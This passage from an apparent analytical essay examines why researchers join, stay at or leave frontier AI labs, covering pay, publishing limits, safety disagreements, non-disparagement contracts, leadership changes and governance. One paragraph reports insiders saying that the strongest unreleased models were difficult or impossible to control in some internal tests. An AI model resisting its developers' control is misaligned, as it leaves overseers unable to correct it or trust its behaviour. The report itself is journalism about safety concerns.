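Calculating retention across the whole workforce avoids that problem, but as labs hire more salespeople, lawyers and accountants, the overall rate depends less on whether researchers stay. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's employees between early 2025 and 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

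Seniority matters at least as much as job title, and an arrivals-to-departures ratio ignores it. A lab that loses the head of a training programme and hires two recent graduates has a ratio of 2. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal records to show that junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, as 华尔街见闻 reported. Anthropic's newcomers may therefore replace more of the experience lost when people leave than a simple count suggests, though they still have to learn how the lab works.

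Studies of well-known individuals have the opposite weakness, because they leave out everyone who stayed. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) found that the founders of Anthropic spent two to four years at OpenAI, and that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, averaged three to four. It concluded that the most technically significant people do not stay anywhere for long. But everyone in these two groups had left OpenAI to found a company. If ten researchers left a lab after three years and ninety stayed for twenty, a study of only the ten would reach the same conclusion.

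Profiles also don't show why someone left. Meta announced about 21,000 layoffs between November 2022 and March 2023, and many of the people in SignalFire's two-year group would have joined shortly before. Meta's 64% retention rate may therefore reflect layoffs as much as resignations.

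## What researchers say about joining, staying and leaving

Economists have studied what researchers want from a job by surveying them and examining the offers they receive. Much of this work concerns the freedom to publish, which companies often restrict but universities rarely do.

### What scientists will give up in order to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts. Many had several job offers at once, so he could compare the salaries that different employers offered the same person.

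Comparing different scientists' salaries would be misleading, because able people get better offers of every kind. Suppose a company that allows publishing offers a very able biologist $90,000, and one that forbids it offers her $100,000. Similar companies offer a less able biologist $63,000 and $70,000. If the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the one without, a salary survey will show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more, even though either of them would have to accept 10% less to publish.

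Stern compared the job offers each person received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Jobs at employers that let their scientists publish paid roughly a quarter less. The pattern held when he left out offers from universities. Publishing may not account for the whole difference, though, since companies that allow it may also have more interesting projects.

People who choose industry may care less about this freedom in the first place. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, asked more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering how much they wanted independence, publication, recognition from other scientists and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry wanted these things less and cared more about salary and access to resources. Secrecy should therefore make it only a little harder for a lab to recruit and keep such people.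 It should be a bigger obstacle for DeepMind, which hired many researchers who could have become professors.

An average price also hides large differences between people. For *The Price of Silence*, researchers asked 1,400 junior life scientists to choose between industry jobs that allowed publishing and otherwise similar jobs that restricted it. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted much more. If half of a lab's researchers would accept secrecy for no extra pay and the other half want 20% more, the average price is 10%. But a lab that raises everyone's pay by 10% overpays the first half and still loses the second. Those it loses may be its best people, because abler and better-trained scientists in the study tended to ask for more.

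Scientists who wanted to publish mainly to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. AI labs can probably satisfy the first group without many papers, because researchers can build a reputation on X instead. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that labs let researchers celebrate their work and criticise competitors there fairly freely.

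Keeping the second group may be worthwhile. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of industrial scientists and engineers with their patents, and found that people with a strong taste for science produced more novel and more influential inventions. But the survey defined this taste as a wish for intellectual challenge, independence and a contribution to society, all of which a lab can offer to some extent while keeping its methods secret.

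### Publishing and products at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and made approval harder to get. According to Fortune (2026), the new rules particularly affected research that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company.

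A former DeepMind engineer told Fortune that most people who arrived before ChatGPT had joined "to be part of an AI research lab". In the Stanford startup study's terms, DeepMind had changed what attached these people to the company. Startups in the study that made such changes tended to lose their long-serving staff.

But most of those who left joined competing labs, and a researcher tired of secrecy would gain little by moving to Anthropic or OpenAI. The publication rules may have made people more willing to consider other offers, but they do not explain which offers people accepted.

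Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, is a better example of someone who left for scientific freedom. He resigned in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he told the *New York Times* he would have more leeway to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, and might make decisions that were not purely in his new company's financial interest. Saying this could help him recruit scientists, but he also gave up a very senior post at a rich company to start his own.

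Three current employees and a former employee told Fortune (2026) about tensions inside the lab as models were delayed and well-known colleagues left. Some of Axios's sources at the company blamed low morale for part of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next flagship model. The delay could equally have caused the low morale, and four people's accounts are not enough to establish which came first.

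### Pay, chips and influence

Some researchers move because they get offers that are hard to refuse, and others because they want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some also expect AI to do more of the work of building new models, which would make their skills less valuable. That gives them a reason to take the money now, even if they would be happier where they are. Late-vesting shares are a weak incentive to stay for someone who expects to be much easier to replace in four years.

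Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. The worry is reasonable. Anthropic has since gone public, so newcomers can no longer get shares before the listing, and recruits who joined mainly to do so may leave once they can sell. People who came only for money also seem the least likely to do the hard-to-measure work that concerned Holmstrom and Milgrom.

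People who change jobs for money rarely say so publicly. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, said she was leaving because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused position. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to build their successors. Both accounts could be true, but readers could learn little from her announcement about what had attracted her to the new job.

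Researchers also told Axios that they wanted computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reported that many researchers at DeepMind were frustrated by limited access to Google's own AI chips, which Google also sells to Anthropic. Google allocates computing capacity years in advance among research teams, its products and cloud customers, but one source said that priorities could change with little notice. The complaint about chips fits the pattern of departures better than the one about publishing, because a researcher who cannot get enough of Google's chips at DeepMind might get more of them by joining Anthropic.

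Influence is harder to observe, but researchers at OpenAI appear to have a lot of it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers there had publicly criticised. Employees told Curi they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor said AI companies' chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

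An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that internal debate was good but that the company's policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Political pressure had also grown, so executives might have changed course without their staff's influence. The researchers are probably right that they mattered, since they are scarce and could easily find other jobs, but they are likely to overestimate how much.

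### Safety and trust

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said that neither company was "acting responsibly". The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the reply.

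Coxon later gave a fuller account to *New York* magazine, which interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. 虎嗅's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, reports that he had joined Anthropic in May, about four months before he left. He decided to leave after discussing the next year's plans with the company's head of research. He recalled that some of those involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. Bremmer's objection therefore applies somewhat to Coxon's judgement of Anthropic, but much less to his judgement of the industry.

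The others left for different reasons. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about how people would cope with losing their work. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, later founded an organisation to audit AI companies because he did not think they should audit themselves. Neither reason depends on believing that AI will soon escape human control. Both wanted to do work that an outsider might do better, and a higher salary would probably not have kept them.

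Several of the eight already believed that AI was dangerous when they joined, so their estimate of the danger may have changed less than their trust in their employers. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In his view, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful models, OpenAI by emphasising the benefits of AI and playing down the worst risks, and Anthropic by emphasising the risks and portraying its competitors as irresponsible.

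Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, called this reasoning a moral debt. A company takes risks today to gain power and promises to use it well later. It can postpone repayment as long as competitors keep advancing. He also said that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to objections and agreeing with them, but then did nothing.

He had earlier told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can), and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He thought those who left had given up one by one. At the yearly departure rate SignalFire found for OpenAI's recruits, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, not 14. The count is one former employee's estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for these departures to be ordinary turnover.

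Sam Altman partly agreed that the two sides did not suit each other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work. Employers and departing employees seldom give such similar accounts, though the two sides would still disagree about who was right.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, objected more to the way the company operated than to its intentions. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI labs should run like nuclear power stations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had worked on the safety reports for twelve model releases, and said he and his colleagues were too busy moving from one release to the next to consider fundamental changes.

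Military work was another reason people left Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over the company's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology. One was Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher. He had spent months asking for stronger restrictions and said the agreement lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal, so most of them probably stayed.

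### Dissent among current staff

Some people who share these concerns argue for changes without resigning. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for "pacing the frontier", and several of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his criticisms while still working at Anthropic. Hours before he resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, though he was not sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted his post.

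In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that by November, many employees at both companies doubted that the strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Her sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

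OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some of them outside the two companies. Those interviews are enough to show that a serious argument is going on, but not to estimate how many employees agree, since OpenAI alone has thousands. The petition gives a firmer minimum for that number, although signing it is a much smaller commitment than resigning.

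The dispute also matters for retention because the usual remedies may not work. A lab can give a frustrated researcher more chips or let her publish an old result, but if she wants it to stop training models, it cannot satisfy her without giving up its place at the frontier. Slowing down might also drive away colleagues who joined to build the most capable models.

### Contracts that limit criticism

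Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that former OpenAI employees complained in 2024 that the company had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former employer. OpenAI had tied the agreements to shares that employees had already earned. One employee, Kokotajlo, refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, but he kept his shares. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

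A similar dispute broke out at DeepMind in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff in London objected to contract terms that limited what they could say in public. The terms restrict criticism for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported Google's response that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new recruits' contracts. Researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. Their request is understandable, because future managers could start enforcing a clause that current managers ignore.

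OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October, which may also have made others more careful. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe. It did not accuse them of dissent, but an employee may find it hard to warn the public about an unreleased model without revealing something confidential.

These restrictions keep some critics quiet, so public statements probably understate how many people left unhappy. But people with strong objections are much more likely to write an essay or speak to a magazine than people who left for better pay or a shorter commute. Published accounts therefore probably overstate how often people leave over safety or principle, even if every account is honest.

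### Reasons for staying

People who stay at a lab rarely have to explain why, and some of the best descriptions of their reasons come from people who eventually left. Coxon said that staying was partly a way of coping with feeling powerless, because he could at least watch the next model being trained. After Kokotajlo resigned, another researcher told him that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. A person who leaves a frontier lab gives up inside information, colleagues and access to computing power, as well as salary.

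Coxon also described strong loyalty at Anthropic, where employees called themselves "ants" and would move to less prestigious or less interesting work if they thought it would help the company's mission. This resembles the commitment blueprint in the Stanford study. Such loyalty could explain part of Anthropic's high retention, but so could the rapid rise in its share value over the same period.

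Fear of AI is not enough to make people leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, said in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and he still works there. Someone with that view might stay because he thinks he can reduce the danger from inside, or because he trusts Anthropic more than its competitors. An anonymous survey of all staff about pay, colleagues, mission and trust could help separate these motives if researchers later compared the answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

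## Recent cases of AI labs losing, buying and replacing people

Since mid-2025, several frontier labs have lost or replaced the people who led their model development. The models these labs released afterwards are early, rough evidence of how much those people mattered.

### Google DeepMind changes its leaders

In May 2026 Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, "to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here*. Google still hadn't released the model when it announced Gemini 4 at the end of September.

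| 2026 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| June | Noam Shazeer leaves for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its launch date |
| July | | Google is training Gemini 4 |
| 5 August | Demis Hassabis hands over to Koray Kavukcuoglu; Jeff Dean and three colleagues leave | Gemini 3.5 Pro is still in testing |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | | Argon becomes available to everyone |
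| 28 October | | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Mid-November | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon follow |

Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper at Google and left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license that company's technology, largely to get him back, but he left again less than two years later. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that this departure and Jumper's became public within the same week.

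Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will try to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. (Some newsletters wrongly reported that Dean had joined Anthropic.) Nolan reported that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Alphabet will therefore share in any profits, which it cannot do with Shazeer's work at OpenAI. But Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu had led the Gemini project together, and within two months only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google.

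There are conflicting accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. He told staff that artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted to concentrate on it. *Semafor* reported that he had already spent about a year handing Gemini and Google's consumer AI products to Kavukcuoglu (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). That would make the August change the last step of a gradual succession.

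Others describe a dispute over the lab's purpose. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) reports that some former colleagues said Hassabis often put science ahead of making money for Google, though his allies there rejected this. Senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed his successor. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top. Alphabet did not explain the timing. The accounts may differ mainly in emphasis, because a founder who preferred science might well have been glad to go and his employer glad to have someone more commercial in charge.

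### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

The departures probably explain little of the delay. Google had expected to launch the model in June, so it must have done most of the training before Shazeer left.

Coding was the immediate problem. In May, according to Search Engine Journal, Pichai said Google was "a bit behind" on coding agents and linked this to its lack of a popular coding product that would supply useful data. In late June, engineers updated the model's training data to improve its coding, but the results disappointed them.

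Current and former employees also blamed the delay on how Google was organised. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams were running overlapping coding projects, and many people had a say in decisions, according to Business Report's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. This cannot fully explain the delay, because the same organisation was releasing its smaller Flash models faster than ever.

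*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason for the difference. Flash models need fewer chips to modify, so several teams could test different improvements at once, while changes to the larger Pro model used more of a limited supply. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google's success with small models therefore raised the standard for its large one, while the chip supply allowed fewer attempts to meet it.

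### Why Gemini 4 did better

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. Google's Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Carbon took first place in October with 59, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The company had changed the index in between, and Argon's score on the new version was 50, nine points below Carbon's. Carbon still trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 slightly on coding agents, historically Google's weak point.

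The recovery came less than two months after the change of leader, too soon for the new leader to have caused most of it. In July, Pichai said that Google was already training Gemini 4 and that competing at the frontier would require a much larger base model (9to5Google, 2026). Google later described Argon's pretraining as its largest so far. By 15 September, six weeks after the handover, the model was on a public comparison site under the name "3.8 Flash", according to 茄子.

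The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help researchers design, train and correct their successors. Google had also said that such methods helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it released in early September. They may also have helped with Gemini 4, but the larger training run is at least as good an explanation, and outsiders cannot separate the two. A third possible explanation is the group of engineers that Google had assembled by April to improve coding, in which Kavukcuoglu and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were directly involved.

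Kavukcuoglu therefore deserves some credit for Gemini 4 because of work he did before his promotion. He also shares responsibility for 3.5 Pro, which stalled when he already oversaw Gemini. Comparing the lab before and after 5 August mostly means comparing his work in two different jobs.

Gemini 4 is also weak evidence of how much the departures harmed Google. Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals were still there when Google planned the model, and at least two of them were there when training began. Gemini 4 may have benefited from nearly everything they knew, so a model planned after they left would be a better test.

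Outsiders seem to have overestimated the short-term disruption. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, cited organisational churn among its reasons for expecting the flagship Gemini 4 to reach the general public around June 2027. It gave a 10% chance of a release before 15 March 2027, but Google released the model five months before that date.

The lab has meanwhile become more commercial. Google has moved several product teams into DeepMind, whose releases this autumn included coding tools and speech software as well as models, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). Based on the Stanford startup study, this shift could lead more of the lab's long-serving staff to leave than the change of leader will.

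### Meta buys a research group

Meta had already lost most of the people who built Llama, its first well-known language model, when it began making enormous pay offers. By May 2025, only three of the fourteen people named on the 2023 Llama paper still worked at the company, according to *Business Insider*. Llama 4 had disappointed many programmers in April, and Meta had postponed the model's largest version.

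In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge and eleven new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI.

Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the sums were not all signing bonuses. Newspapers reported packages of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, and about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

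These sums look less strange when compared with the price of chips. Deitke's package comes to about $62.5 million a year, while Google's deal with SpaceX for 110,000 GPUs costs about $11 billion a year. A researcher who found a way to get 0.6% more out of that many chips would earn back that pay. But it is hard to know beforehand who will find one, and Meta had to judge people partly by work they had done in teams at other labs.

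Despite the money, at least two of Meta's new researchers returned to OpenAI within two months, one of them after less than a month. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened within days of arriving to go back, according to the *Financial Times*. Meta then made him chief scientist of the new group. Pang left for OpenAI after about seven months, The Information reported.

The newcomers also affected Meta's existing staff. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the small group, mostly new recruits, that was building its next models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had founded Meta's main AI research laboratory in 2013, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. He later criticised the new leadership for its lack of research experience. LeCun had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence,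 so he might have left anyway, but hiring the new team clearly sped up the break-up of Meta's existing research group.

The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement. Shao reported that a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, overtook every Google model on the Intelligence Index at the start of September. Wang celebrated by posting "gemini who?" on X. Google regained its lead over Meta's model within a month. In October, another Meta model, Muse Wonder, still beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis.

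Meta got much closer to the frontier in little more than a year, which is good evidence that a rich company that has fallen behind can become competitive again by spending heavily. It is weaker evidence that the largest pay packages were worth the money, because Meta also replaced its managers and its technical approach at the same time. It spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and planned to spend well over $100 billion in 2026. Able researchers on lower pay might have done nearly as well with the same chips.

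Meta's results also do not contradict the research on team-specific capital. Several of the recruits had worked together at OpenAI, so Meta was partly buying existing partnerships. Baghai and colleagues found that partnerships of this kind survived a change of employer.

### OpenAI pays people to stay

At the end of June 2025, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and he promised to reconsider their pay.

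In August, just before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff. *The Verge* reported that the bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, depending on role and seniority. OpenAI spread the payments over two years, so people who left early would give up part of the money.

OpenAI also made its shares vest sooner. Many technology companies have a vesting cliff, a period at the start of a job during which an employee earns no shares. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December. Suppose a new researcher receives 4,800 shares over four years, or 100 a month, and leaves after eleven months. That person would have got nothing under the twelve-month cliff, but keeps 1,100 shares now that there is no cliff.

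This was meant mainly to attract recruits, although it also makes it easier for staff to leave when competitors are trying to hire them. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that it would also let new employees take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares. Her argument is close to Manso's, since employees dismissed before a vesting cliff leave without any shares.

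The two policies work in opposite directions, and OpenAI seems to have aimed them at different people. The bonuses gave experienced staff a reason to stay, and the faster vesting reduced the risk for newcomers. Neither policy has a comparison group, so although OpenAI kept losing researchers, it might have lost more without the bonuses.

Meta's hiring did no obvious damage to OpenAI's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about five weeks after Zuckerberg announced his new group, too soon for the losses to have had much effect. A year later, GPT-6 Astra was still level with Google's best model. OpenAI had thousands of employees and was recruiting quickly, so losing about a dozen researchers was a much smaller shock than it would have been to a startup.

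### Startups that lost their co-founders

Three of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI left before 2026, and the other eight left in the first three months of that year.

All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI left or stepped back between 2024 and March 2026. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. That July xAI released Grok 4, which briefly led the Intelligence Index. Igor Babuschkin left in August to start an investment firm. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because he had Lyme disease. Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba and Toby Pohlen left in February, the month SpaceX bought xAI, and the last four left in March.

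The order of events fits the idea that the founders mattered, since xAI reached the frontier while nine of the eleven were there and fell behind after they had gone. But Musk said that his reorganisation of xAI in February had required parting with some people, so at least some of the departures may have been dismissals by a chief executive who was already dissatisfied with the company's progress. Yang left because of illness. The count of eleven lost founders therefore exaggerates how many people judged xAI and decided to go elsewhere.

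The company did not collapse technically either. In October 2026 its Grok 4.7 model scored 1,638 on the test of office work, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,609, though Carbon had a clear lead in several other areas. An organisation that keeps its data centres, code and most of its engineers can apparently stay fairly close to the frontier without its founders.

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started in February 2025, had less to fall back on. Investors gave it about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that summer, before it had released a product. News reports usually list six co-founders (Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz), at least four of whom have left.

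Tulloch left first. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had turned down a Meta package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description that Meta called inaccurate, but he joined Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Within hours, OpenAI said it was rehiring Zoph, Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Weng left later.

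The January departures resemble Rajan and Zingales's watchmaker example, except that OpenAI already had the chips, so three people could leave on the same day without raising money.

Thinking Machines appointed Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used PyTorch software, to replace Zoph. In October 2025 the company had released its first product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt open models, so it could earn money without first training a leading model of its own. In March 2026 it announced an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing capacity. Investors and suppliers were evidently still willing to back it, but most of the founders, who had raised $2 billion on their reputations, had left within about a year and a half, before the company could show what they could build together.

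Safe Superintelligence lost only one founder. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, when its valuation was $32 billion, and Sutskever refused. Gross, the chief executive, left on 29 June and joined Meta. Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president.

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November that Gross was the only person from the company who had joined Meta. Employees do not always follow a departing chief executive, particularly when the scientist who attracted them stays. The company had planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system, so it had no product whose quality could fall. The main loss may have been some of Sutskever's time, since he now had to run the company as well as its research.

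### Anthropic's seven co-founders

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company when it filed in October 2026. The table covers everyone usually named as a founder, including the chief executive.

| Lab | Founders | Still there | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | October 2026, after nearly six years |
| OpenAI | 11 | 3 | End of 2024, after nine years |
| xAI | 12 | 1 | March 2026, after about three years |
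| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | At most 2 | 2026, in its second year |
| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 2 | July 2025, after one year |

It is unlikely to be luck that all seven founders stayed. If each had had a 10% chance of leaving every year, independently of the others, the chance of all seven staying that long would have been about 1 in 70. At 5% a year, it would have been about 1 in 8. Their decisions were surely not independent, though, because Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, and people who have risked their careers together have reason to consider what the others will do.

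Anthropic's present success also cannot explain why its founders stayed at first. The company released its first chatbot to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and trailed OpenAI for about another year. All seven founders stayed through that period, though they may have expected to do well, and investors kept raising the value of their shares.

The company's success since 2024 has almost certainly helped to keep its founders. Few people would want to leave their company just as its models became the best available and its value reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The money may give the founders less reason to stay than it would give others, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the influence that comes with their jobs has also grown.

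The seven had all worked at OpenAI and most left within a few months of each other, so their loyalty to Anthropic does not simply reflect a dislike of changing jobs. They left partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, which meant that Anthropic's founders already agreed with one another. That agreement could explain both their loyalty and some of the company's success, even if neither caused the other.

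Continuity could also have helped Anthropic directly. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic did not have to work out again how they should collaborate, or persuade a new leader to keep betting on large models. Jaravel and colleagues found that partnerships became more valuable as the partners worked on more projects together, so this advantage should have grown.

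OpenAI is the best evidence that the importance of continuity can be overstated. It lost all seven of these people around the beginning of 2021, and six of its own eleven founders had left by the time it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it still led the industry. Google DeepMind reached first place on the Intelligence Index within three months of losing most of Gemini's leaders. Both companies had large staffs and plenty of computing power, which Anthropic lacked in its early years. Keeping a founding team together may matter most while a lab is small and has few other people who know how to train a large model.

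March's simulation suggests that agreement also has a drawback, because seven founders who chose each other for their shared views could be slow to notice that their approach had stopped working. Nothing in Anthropic's results suggests this yet, but the founders' approach has been successful throughout, so they have not had to abandon it. Nearly six good years cannot show whether the seven would stay together after a failed model, or after one of them came to doubt the whole strategy.

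## Who controls the lab: charters, trusts and share classes

If Anthropic's founders fell out after a failed model, the outcome would depend partly on who had the legal power to dismiss whom. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual rules about that power because each wanted investors' money without giving them final control. DeepMind's founders tried to get such rules only after selling their company.

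### What a public benefit corporation must do

The directors of an ordinary American company may spend money on staff, customers or good causes, but they should be able to defend the spending as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists what the directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated purpose, which in Anthropic's case is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

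Public benefit corporation status allows a lab's directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model six months early, at some risk to the public. Directors of an ordinary company who chose to wait would have to argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more than the delay. Directors of a public benefit corporation could cite the risk to the public, but they could also release the model and say they had weighed the risk against the profit.

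Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue over this duty, and they are the people least likely to complain that a company has put profit first. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a major exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Two per cent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at its offering price, so before the company listed only a few very large investors could have sued. Now about 24,000 shares are enough. Even when shareholders can sue, courts uphold any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not plainly unreasonable.

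The company can also change the purpose stated in its charter. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. How firmly a charter binds a company depends on the vote needed to amend it, though this particular edit looks harmless.

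### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a company under its control to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the non-profit.

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit chose the chief executive and owed their duty to the mission. They could also declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. OpenAI warned investors that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had no seat on the board.

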